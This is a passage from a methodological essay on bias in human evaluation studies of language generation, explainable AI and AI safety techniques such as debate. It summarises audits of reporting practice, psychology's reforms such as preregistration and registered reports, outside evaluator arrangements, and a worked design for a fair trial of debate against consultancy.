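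The rate for order alone may be lower, because a paper could qualify just by mentioning that raters scored fluency and accuracy on the same screen. Order could have mattered in most of these studies, because in 83% of the papers that gave the relevant numbers, every annotator saw every item, so practice, fatigue and early impressions could have built up.

Bojic, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical Evaluation Framework*, reviewed 173 papers published between 2019 and 2023 at five leading language-processing conferences. They found that 24 papers (14%) specified a way of reducing bias, which they discuss as a protection against order effects. The interval here is narrower, at about 10% to 20%. The two audits cover different years, but Bojic and colleagues drew on the earlier one in designing their data form, so both audits may have missed some of the same things.

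This figure may also be too high. Bojic and colleagues list having several people assess the same item as one remedy, but this doesn't remove an order effect unless those people see the items in different orders.

Bojic and colleagues suggest that researchers may skip these methods because of the cost, especially of counterbalancing. I doubt that cost explains much of it, since shuffling a list takes one line of code, and van der Lee and colleagues thought that randomisation should usually be enough. Counterbalancing is awkward in small studies, and the median study in the later audit had three evaluators, who can't be divided evenly between two orders. Researchers can still give each evaluator a separately shuffled list.

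### Missing questions and missing samples

Many papers omit details more basic than the order of the items. Howcroft, Belz and colleagues (2020), in *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation*, examined 165 papers on language generation from 2000 to 2019. These contained 478 evaluations, each of a single quality such as readability. The papers didn't give the question raters answered for 311 of the evaluations (65%), and didn't define the quality being rated for 279 (58%).

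Readers can't check whether a question was leading unless they can see its wording. Raters can infer the answer the researchers hope for from "How much clearer is the new version?" but not from "Which version is clearer, if either?" A paper would probably describe either question as "we asked raters about clarity".

Howcroft and colleagues recorded 16 attributes of each evaluation, but none covered order, randomisation or blinding. In 72 of the evaluations, raters compared outputs with one another instead of scoring them one at a time. Position effects are an obvious risk in such comparisons, but the audit doesn't show how many of the researchers randomised the positions.

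Unclear papers are also hard to audit. When nine of the auditors separately coded the same ten papers, their agreement on which quality each evaluation had measured was only 0.12, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They attribute this partly to unclear reporting in the papers. An audit of whether raters were "blind" might have similar trouble, because the word has many meanings.

Many papers also don't report how they chose the items that people rated. Researchers often have people rate only a small part of a test set, and a team with an allegiance to its own system could pick the part where that system does well. *Better than Random* (2024) looked at 270 papers that evaluated a subset in this way and found that up to 39.3% didn't explain how they had chosen it. The review by Bojic and colleagues is consistent with this figure. In their sample, 60% of papers chose items at random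 and 3% described another method, which leaves 37%.

In *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws*, Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023) looked for past evaluations that other laboratories could repeat. Only 13% of papers had both low enough barriers to repetition and enough obtainable information. The team then selected experiments to reproduce, but all but one had flaws serious enough to make reproduction of doubtful value. They had to change their plan and standardise each experiment before having it repeated twice.

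The 13% is a rate for reproducibility in general, not for blinding or counterbalancing. But the flawed experiments came from papers that had passed a check for available information, so even well-documented studies can be flawed. An audit based only on what papers report would have missed some of these problems.

### How many explanations researchers test on people

In explainable AI, which includes the heatmaps and attribution charts described earlier, the best-known audit figure is the share of papers that report a human study at all. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on the subject in Scopus, a database of research papers. Only 253 used words in the title or abstract that suggested testing with people. The team discarded 16 as off topic, read the other 237 and found that 128 reported some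 kind of human study. Those 128 were 54% of the papers the team read and 0.7% of all the papers it found.

Suh and colleagues arrived at 0.7% by counting every paper that failed their keyword search as having no human study. They searched for words like "human" or "user" just before words like "experiment", "evaluation" or "interview". They didn't search for "user study" or "participants", so they would have missed an abstract that described "a user study with 200 participants", and the true rate is probably higher. They argue that even if their search was wrong by a factor of ten, the rate would be only 7%.

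Other surveys have found much higher rates. Suh and colleagues cite a survey by Nauta and colleagues of 300 papers from top AI conferences, about one in five of which evaluated their explanations with users. *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations* (Keane, Kenny and colleagues, 2021) found user studies in 36 of 117 papers on counterfactual explanations, which might, for example, tell a rejected applicant "if you earned $1,000 more, you would have got the loan".

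| Papers counted | Number of papers | Share with a human study |
|---|---|---|
| Suh and colleagues, all papers found by keyword | 18,254 | 0.7% |
| Suh and colleagues, on-topic papers with human-testing terms | 237 | 54% |
| Nauta and colleagues, top AI conferences | 300 | about 20% |
| Keane and colleagues, all papers on counterfactual explanations | 117 | 31% |
| Keane and colleagues, papers proposing a method (tests of that method only) | 100 | 25% |

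These rates differ mainly because the surveys use different denominators. The last row is a better guide than the first to how often researchers test a new explanation method, though it covers only one kind of explanation and is now five years old. Keane and colleagues' own headline figure is 21%, apparently because they divided the same 25 papers by all 117.

Keane and colleagues also found that only 7 of the 100 method papers tested one method against another. The other tests typically compared an explanation with no explanation, the comparison that expectations and extra time are most likely to distort. Keane and colleagues call many of the user studies "methodologically questionable", citing small samples, poor statistics and designs that nobody could reproduce, but they don't count how many had each fault.

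Suh and colleagues reported similar problems in the 128 human studies they found. Thirteen didn't report how many people took part, and three gave only an approximate number. Many didn't disclose how the participants were related to the authors, so readers can't tell whether the raters were strangers or colleagues. Some asked participants to choose between the authors' explanation and one that was clearly worse, for instance because it contained grammatical errors, which would be an unfair test even if the participants were blinded.

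### What reviews of user studies recorded

Reviews that select papers for their human studies can give more detail about study design. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, analysed 97 papers with user studies from leading conferences. In slightly more than 55%, each person worked under only one condition. About 30% put everyone through every condition, and 15% mixed the two approaches. The order of conditions could therefore have affected the results in about 45% of the papers. The survey's account of experimental designs doesn't report how many of these balanced or randomised the order.

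Researchers favoured designs with several conditions per person when participants were hard to find. One such study had 14 medical professionals and another had five radiologists. With five people and two conditions, the most even split is three in one order and two in the other. If practice adds 8 points to everyone's second score, the average difference between conditions is off by 8 × (3 − 2)/5, or 1.6 points. The team can remove this error by averaging the difference within each order group and then averaging the two results, but only if it has recorded which condition each person saw first.

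Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 studies of whether heatmaps help people with image tasks. The maps sometimes improved performance but often had no effect or even did harm, and the result depended heavily on what the researchers compared them with. The comparisons ranged from no explanation to maps made without using the AI system, which supports the earlier point about placebos.

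Müller included studies regardless of methodological quality and published a table describing each on 70 variables. This makes the collection a good starting point for counting order controls and blinding. A review that included only well-designed studies would make these controls look more common than they are.

### Preregistration and human baselines

Human-computer interaction has a longer tradition of experiments with people. *Towards Sustainable Research Data Management in Human-Computer Interaction* (2023) used a program to search papers from CHI, the field's main conference, for 15 terms associated with open research. The share of papers containing at least one of the terms rose from 12% in 2016 (66 of 545) to 20% in 2019 (144 of 703).

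The share of papers that preregistered a study was probably far below 20%, because "preregistration" was only one of the terms. Others included "source code" and "GDPR", the European privacy law, so a paper about privacy with no experiment would have counted.

Shared code would let outsiders check the order of presentation even when the paper doesn't mention it. But *Revibing Code from Papers* (2026) cites studies in which only 2% to 3.5% of CHI authors shared their code.

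Reports of human baselines, the scores people get on tests designed for AI, also often omit details of how people were tested. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited the reports behind 101 benchmarks in a popular toolkit for testing models that interpret images. Of these, 49 included a human baseline, but only one gave a time limit for its annotators and only one gave the screen resolution. The audit had fields for recruitment and for how people saw the material, but no separate field for order or blinding.

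### Fifteen studies, control by control

The main experiments on debate, critiques and interpretability are few enough to compare directly. The table below covers five controls:

- *Position* means random or balanced placement, where people see rival answers or outputs together.
- *Sequence* means any step against practice or carry-over, where people work under more than one condition or rate items from more than one method.
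- *Participant knowledge* means that participants couldn't tell which condition they were in. It doesn't apply to debates, whose format a judge can't help seeing, or to feature ratings, where the participants are the raters.
- *Blind scoring* means that raters didn't know which method had produced what they were rating. It doesn't apply where an answer key settles the main result.
- *Independence* means that the judges or raters had no connection to the authors or the developer.

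"Reported" means that the researchers describe such a control, and "absent" means that their account shows they didn't use one. "Not reported" means that their account doesn't make clear whether they used one. A dash means that the point wasn't rated.

| Study | Position | Sequence | Participant knowledge | Blind scoring | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Debate** | | | | | |
| Parrish and colleagues, single-turn | – | Reported | Not applicable | Not applicable | Reported |
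| Parrish and colleagues, two-turn | – | Not reported | Not applicable | Not applicable | – |
| Michael and colleagues | Reported | Absent | Not applicable | Not applicable | Absent |
| Khan and colleagues | Reported | Reported | Not applicable | Not applicable | Reported |
| Rahman and colleagues | – | Absent | Not applicable | Not applicable | Reported |
| **Critiques and assistants** | | | | | |
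| Saunders and colleagues | Not applicable | Not reported | Absent | Not reported | Absent |
| Bowman and colleagues | Not applicable | Absent | Absent | Not applicable | Absent |
| McAleese and colleagues | – | Not reported | Absent | Reported | Absent |
| Wen and colleagues | Not applicable | Not reported | Reported | Not applicable | Reported |
| Jain and colleagues, main round | Not applicable | Not applicable | Absent | Not applicable | Reported |
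| **Interpretability** | | | | | |
| Dinu and colleagues | Reported | Not applicable | Reported | Not applicable | Reported |
| Colin and colleagues | Not applicable | Not applicable | Reported | Not applicable | Reported |
| Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues | Not applicable | Reported | Not applicable | Reported | Not reported |
| Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues | Not applicable | Reported | Not applicable | Reported | Not reported |
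| Dunefsky and colleagues | Not applicable | Reported | Not applicable | Reported | Absent |

Researchers reported blind scoring in four of the five studies where it applied. Protection against order effects was less common. Of the 12 studies in which order mattered, five reported some protection, four left it unclear whether they had any, and three used an unbalanced order. None of the four studies that compared AI help with no help hid the difference from participants.

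The standard for "reported" is low. Khan and colleagues meet it for sequence only because they withheld feedback during the test, which doesn't stop habits from carrying over between formats. The independence column is also lenient, because it covers only the judges and raters. If it also required that people without a stake design the study, OpenAI's tests of its own critics and Google DeepMind's tests of its own autoencoders would fail, however they recruited their judges and raters.

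### What silence in a paper means

A paper that doesn't mention a control may still have used it. Conference papers have page limits, and survey software can shuffle items without the authors thinking of it as part of the design. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* describes a field without common standards, so many authors would have had no checklist to remind them. The rates in the audits are rates of reporting, which relate to use as follows:

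share that mention a control = share that use it × share of users who mention it

The audits can't show how often researchers use an order control without reporting it. If everyone who uses one reports it, the 14% that Bojic and colleagues found is the rate of use. If only half report it, the rate of use is 28%, and about one in six of the papers that don't mention the control used it. If only a fifth report it, the rate of use is 70%.

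If a paper doesn't mention a balanced order, that is still some evidence that the study didn't use one. A balanced order makes a result more believable and takes one sentence to describe, so researchers who used one have a reason to report it. Rahman and colleagues' paper, for example, mentions its fixed order only in an appendix. Someone auditing only the main text would have marked the order "not reported", and the control was in fact missing.

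The opposite error is possible too, because an auditor who counts mentions of blinding would include "double-blind" trials that left some groups unblinded.

The 15 studies in the table were also not drawn at random. They are prominent studies that describe their methods in enough detail to discuss. Suppose that 20 of 100 studies balance the order, and that a reviewer picks 30% of those and 10% of the rest. The reviewer would have six balanced studies and eight others, so the apparent rate would be 43% when the true rate is 20%. The five out of 12 in the sequence column therefore can't be used to estimate the rate across the field, or to conclude that safety researchers control for order three times as often as language researchers do.

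A usable estimate of how often studies use these controls would require someone to take every human study from a fixed set of conferences and years, code the controls with written rules, and write to the authors whenever a paper doesn't report whether a control was used. Some authors probably wouldn't reply, since Belz and colleagues included "Unresponsive Authors" in the title of their paper on reproducing human evaluations.

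## Reforms from psychology and a worked trial design

Psychologists began to change how they plan and publish studies in the 2010s, when many well-known findings failed to replicate. The Open Science Collaboration repeated about 100 published experiments and reported in 2015 that 36% replicated, with effects half as large overall as the originals. *Credibility in Social and Personality Psychology* argues that interpreting these figures requires a formal model. If half of the hypotheses psychologists test were true, and each experiment had a 50% chance of detecting a true effect, about 91% of significant results would be correct, but only 46% would replicate.

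Even so, the result pushed psychologists towards several reforms. None deals with every bias in a human study, and some do nothing about the most serious ones.

### Preregistration

A preregistration is a dated public record of a study's hypotheses, design and planned analysis, made before the researchers have any data. It limits the choices an analyst can make after seeing the results, such as which outcome to treat as the main one, but it doesn't improve the design. The team in the invented debate study could have registered its rough consultancy prompt, loaded headings and fixed order, followed the plan exactly and still published a 10-point lead.

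The evidence that preregistration reduces false positives is mixed. Van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023), in *Preregistration in practice*, matched 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar ones that weren't. The average share of positive results was almost the same, at 69% and 68%. Effects were somewhat smaller in the preregistered studies, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The clearest difference was in sample size, with a median of 216 participants in the preregistered studies and 116 in the others. Preregistered studies were also more likely to contain a power analysis, a calculation of how many participants a study needs (55% against 23%).

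Earlier comparisons had found fewer positive results in preregistered work, but their samples included registered reports, which journals accept before anyone knows the results. None of these comparisons is an experiment, since researchers decide for themselves whether to preregister.

Part of the problem is that researchers often depart from their plans. *Selective hypothesis reporting in psychology* compared 459 preregistrations with the articles that followed. Researchers left out at least one registered hypothesis in 52% of the studies, added an unregistered one in 57%, and changed the direction of a prediction in 18%. In 300 pairs of plans and publications, Van den Akker and colleagues also found inconsistencies in how researchers measured variables, collected data and chose statistical models.

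Vague plans are another problem. Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024), in *Do Pre-Registration and Pre-Analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, examined 15,992 test statistics from 314 articles on randomised trials in economics. Registration alone made no detectable difference, but trials that also had a detailed analysis plan showed fewer signs of p-hacking (adjusting an analysis until it becomes significant). Only 44 articles had such a plan, and researchers who write one voluntarily may be more careful anyway. Brodeur and colleagues warn that the link might not hold if journals made plans compulsory.

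They also cite a 2022 study by Oostrom, which found that registration requirements for drug trials reduced sponsorship bias. This is the most relevant evidence that registration can limit bias from people with a stake in the result, though a drug company hiding an unfavourable trial is a different problem from a research team refining its own debate prompt.

### Registered reports

In a registered report, a journal reviews the study plan before the researchers collect any data. If the editor and reviewers approve it, the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the results, provided the authors follow the plan. According to *Practical routes to preregistration*, the journal *Cortex* launched the format in 2013 and more than 300 journals now offer it. Wiseman, Watt and Kornbrot (2019) point out in *Registered reports* that Martin Johnson had already introduced a version in a parapsychology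 journal in the mid-1970s.

This removes the incentive to get a positive result in order to publish. It also lets critics review the design while the team can still change it, so a reviewer could object to a consultancy prompt that took an afternoon to write. But a reviewer who reads only the final prompts may not realise that one of them went through six rewrites.

Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, found that the results supported the first hypothesis in 44% of 71 registered reports and 96% of 152 ordinary psychology papers. Honest reporting seems unlikely to produce 96%, because studies with 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting a true effect) would support only 80% of hypotheses even if all of them were true.

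The main objection is that researchers may choose registered reports for replications or for hypotheses they already doubt, which would lower the share of positive results without reducing bias. That probably explains part of the gap, but it can hardly explain why the ordinary papers had almost no negative results. There is also little sign that the format makes research less original. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers rated registered reports much higher for rigour than ordinary papers on similar topics, and no lower for novelty or creativity.

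Safety researchers also have the practical objection that a model may be out of date by the time reviewers approve the plan. To avoid this, the plan could specify a rule for choosing the model, such as taking the highest scorer on a named benchmark on the day data collection starts.

*Psychology needs to get tired of winning* argues that reforms like these are necessary but don't make a field's knowledge cumulative. A series of faultless registered reports could establish exactly how much debate helps people answer questions about short stories without showing whether it helps them check computer code.

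### Many laboratories, or two opponents

In a multi-site replication, several laboratories run the same protocol and combine their results, so a staff member who drops hints or an unusually careful group of judges at one site has less influence. Brodeur and colleagues cite a study by Kvarven and colleagues that compared meta-analyses of earlier studies with large multi-site replications for 15 psychology findings. The effects in the meta-analyses were about three times as large on average. Pooling the existing debate studies would therefore be a poor substitute for a new trial.

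Defenders of a failed finding often say that the other laboratories lacked the original authors' skill, a claim that Many Labs 4 couldn't settle. A more serious limit is that every site repeats the flaws of the shared protocol, so ten laboratories that all used the invented team's two prompts would get closely matching but wrong results.

Adversarial collaboration deals with that problem more directly, because people who disagree design the study together. Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman set out a procedure for it in 2001. Kahneman and Tversky had found that people often judge a description such as "bank teller and feminist" to be more likely than "bank teller" alone, which it cannot be. Hertwig argued that the error disappears if the question asks how many people out of 100 fit each description, and that some participants had misread the word "and". He and Kahneman agreed on experiments to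 resolve the disagreement, with Mellers as arbiter.

Asking about numbers of people did not remove the error by itself. The error disappeared with Hertwig's clearer wordings once the researchers also removed the filler items, the unrelated descriptions in the list. Hertwig and Kahneman still interpreted the findings differently at the end.

A much larger example is the Cogitate Consortium's test of two theories of consciousness, published in *Nature* in 2025. Supporters of the theories agreed in advance on predictions that would count for or against each. A team committed to neither theory then tested the predictions on 256 people, using three methods of recording brain activity. Some predictions held, but the results also challenged central claims of both theories.

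A fair criticism of adversarial collaboration is that the opponents rarely change their minds. Everyone else can still learn from the result, because neither side can later call a test unfair if it helped design it. Adversarial collaboration is the best remedy for a weak baseline, because it gives one side a reason to strengthen it. It doesn't prevent position effects or demand effects unless one of the opponents thinks of them.

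### Reporting checklists

Many studies are hard to audit because they don't report how participants were assigned, who was blinded or what each group received. Checklists such as CONSORT call for these details. A 2012 Cochrane review by Turner and colleagues compared trials in medical journals that endorsed CONSORT with trials in journals that didn't. Reporting was better in the endorsing journals on 25 of 27 measures, but the difference was statistically significant on only five.

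Researchers can also tick a checklist item without doing what it describes, and reporting a fixed order of conditions does not remove its effects. But researchers who know they will have to report the order may think about it earlier, when they can still shuffle the conditions. A useful checklist for studies of safety techniques would also cover how many versions of each condition the team tried and who wrote the comparison, which medical checklists have little reason to include.

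### Outside evaluators

The most obvious remedy for researcher allegiance is to have someone else run the study. AI companies have recently started to give outsiders access, though for a different purpose. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. METR publishes its own results, and Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate. Anthropic can still require redactions of some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

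METR reported in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR had the right to tell readers about the redactions. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, accepted in a letter to a UK parliamentary committee that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify.

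OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names four outside assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Their terms vary. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project for which it takes no payment. OpenAI approves the staff and can request redactions. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but it will report which requests for access OpenAI declined. In a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo Research says that OpenAI may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

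In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), researchers said that this access is much narrower than OpenAI's chief executive had promised. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

All these arrangements cover evaluations of models and of companies' safeguards, not human trials of debate, critiques or interpretability tools. A human trial could adopt their better terms, such as publication without a veto. It would have much less reason to accept the redactions, because judges' answers to questions about short stories contain no trade secrets.

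An outside team is only a partial remedy. If it runs finished prompts supplied by the inventors, the trial will preserve the advantage the inventors gave their own technique. The team may also want to be hired again, which gives it a reason to favor the technique. The outsiders, or the technique's critics, need control over the comparison condition as well as the data.

### How many judges a fair trial needs

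The following design for a trial of debate against consultancy combines these reforms with the controls from earlier sections. Suppose the team wants an 80% chance of detecting a difference like the one between 84% and 74% in the 2023 human debates, using the usual 5% significance threshold. If every judgment were independent, the number needed in each format would be roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.84 × 0.16 + 0.74 × 0.26) / (0.84 − 0.74)² ≈ 256

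The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold, and the 0.84 in the first bracket comes from the 80% power, not the 84% accuracy. A slightly more exact formula gives about 260.

Judgments by the same person aren't independent, because some people are better judges than others. If each judge answers *m* questions and the correlation between two answers from the same judge is *ρ*, the team has to multiply *n* by the design effect:

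design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

With 20 questions per judge and a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1.95, so each format needs about 505 judgments, or 26 judges (52 in total). The correlation is a guess that the team should check in a pilot. If it were 0.10, each format would need 38 judges.

The assumed difference is a bigger worry, because the 84% and 74% come from a small study whose result was barely significant, and such results tend to overstate the true effect. A better baseline would also shrink the gap. If the real figures were 79% and 74%, a trial with 52 judges would detect the difference only about 28% of the time, and the team would need about 220 judges for 80% power. The team should therefore plan for the smallest difference that would change anyone's decision about using debate. For simplicity, the rest of this example uses 52 judges.

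### Recruiting and pairing the judges

An outside laboratory recruits the judges with an advertisement to "judge arguments about short stories". Anyone who fails a short reading test is excluded before the computer assigns judges to formats. After that, everyone's answers count, including those of judges who are careless or quit halfway. This prevents the selection problem in the COVID-19 debate study, in which only the more thoughtful judges went on to the debates.

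Each judge works in only one format. A crossover would need only about 25 judges, but it would be open to carry-over.

To balance everything else, the computer puts the judges into 26 pairs and randomly assigns one member of each pair to debates. Both members answer the same 20 questions in the same order, so practice, fatigue and difficult questions affect the two formats alike. Each pair gets its own set of questions and newly generated transcripts, so one unusually bad transcript can mislead only one judge.

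The computer also balances the position of the right answer within each set of 20:

| Questions | Right answer on screen | In the debate | In the consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Left | Its debater speaks first | The consultant argues for it |
| 5 | Left | Its debater speaks second | The consultant argues against it |
| 5 | Right | Its debater speaks first | The consultant argues for it |
| 5 | Right | Its debater speaks second | The consultant argues against it |

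A judge who always chose the left answer, or the first speaker, would score exactly 50%. The computer then shuffles the 20 questions so that judges can't spot the pattern.

### Names and a blinding check

The web page calls both kinds of material "the transcript", so judges don't need to learn that another format exists. Laboratory staff and the analyst know the formats only as K and R, and software delivers all instructions.

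After the last question, judges say whether they think the researchers expected people with this kind of transcript to do better than others, worse or about the same, or they can answer "don't know". If judges in the debates mostly say "better" and those in the consultancies mostly say "worse", the neutral names have failed. With 26 people in each group, the check would reveal only a large difference in expectations.

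### A baseline tuned by critics

Researchers who doubt that debate works write the consultancy condition. They get the same model, number of pilot judges and limit of five versions as the debate team, and both teams publish every version they tried.

The critics can change how the consultant presents quotations, how many questions judges may ask and what advice judges get beforehand. But the consultant has to argue as persuasively as it can for whichever answer it gets, and the same procedure has to select the most persuasive draft in both formats. Otherwise, the critics could easily inflate judges' scores with consultancy by making the consultant argue weakly whenever it has the wrong answer.

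Consultancy is a weak baseline even when it is well tuned. Adding a third group of 26 judges, who see only quotations chosen by two opposing advisers, would make the test harder.

### Locking the analysis

The debate team and the critics submit the plan as a registered report and attach the analysis as working code, which leaves less room for interpretation than a written description. For the main analysis, the code subtracts the consultancy judge's score from the debate judge's score in each pair and tests whether the average of the 26 differences is zero. That average would have a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so a measured lead of 10 points would have a 95% interval from roughly 3 to 17.

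Some decisions, such as how to handle a crashed session, have to wait for data. The debate team and the critics make these decisions by blind analysis, using data in which the laboratory has scrambled the format labels within each pair. The laboratory then restores the labels, runs the code and publishes the result with the data. Its contract guarantees payment whichever format wins.

### What the controls cost

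Suppose each judgment takes 15 minutes, a judge costs $30 an hour including fees, and a researcher or programmer costs $100 an hour. A basic crossover with 25 judges, one round of pilots and 200 hours of staff time would cost about $25,000. These are rough estimates of what each control would add:

| Control | Extra work | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral names and advertisement | 1 staff hour | $100 |
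| Balanced order and positions | 4 staff hours | $400 |
| Blinding check | 5 minutes per judge | $130 |
| Locked analysis | 16 staff hours | $1,600 |
| One format per judge | 27 more judges, 5 hours each | $4,050 |
| Outside data collection | 80 staff hours | $8,000 |
| Baseline tuned by critics | 80 staff hours and 50 hours of pilot judging | $9,500 |

The controls would nearly double the cost of the study, to about $49,000. But the first three add only $630 in total, and they would remove the loaded headings, the leading advertisement and the imbalance in answer positions from the invented study. Any team can afford them, even one with no outside partners or registered plan.

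A team that can't pay for everything should give up the outside laboratory before the baseline written by critics. When software runs the sessions and the results are scored against an answer key, a laboratory's own staff have few opportunities to influence the results. A technique's inventors have far more influence over a baseline they write themselves, and neither the software nor the answer key would reveal that influence.
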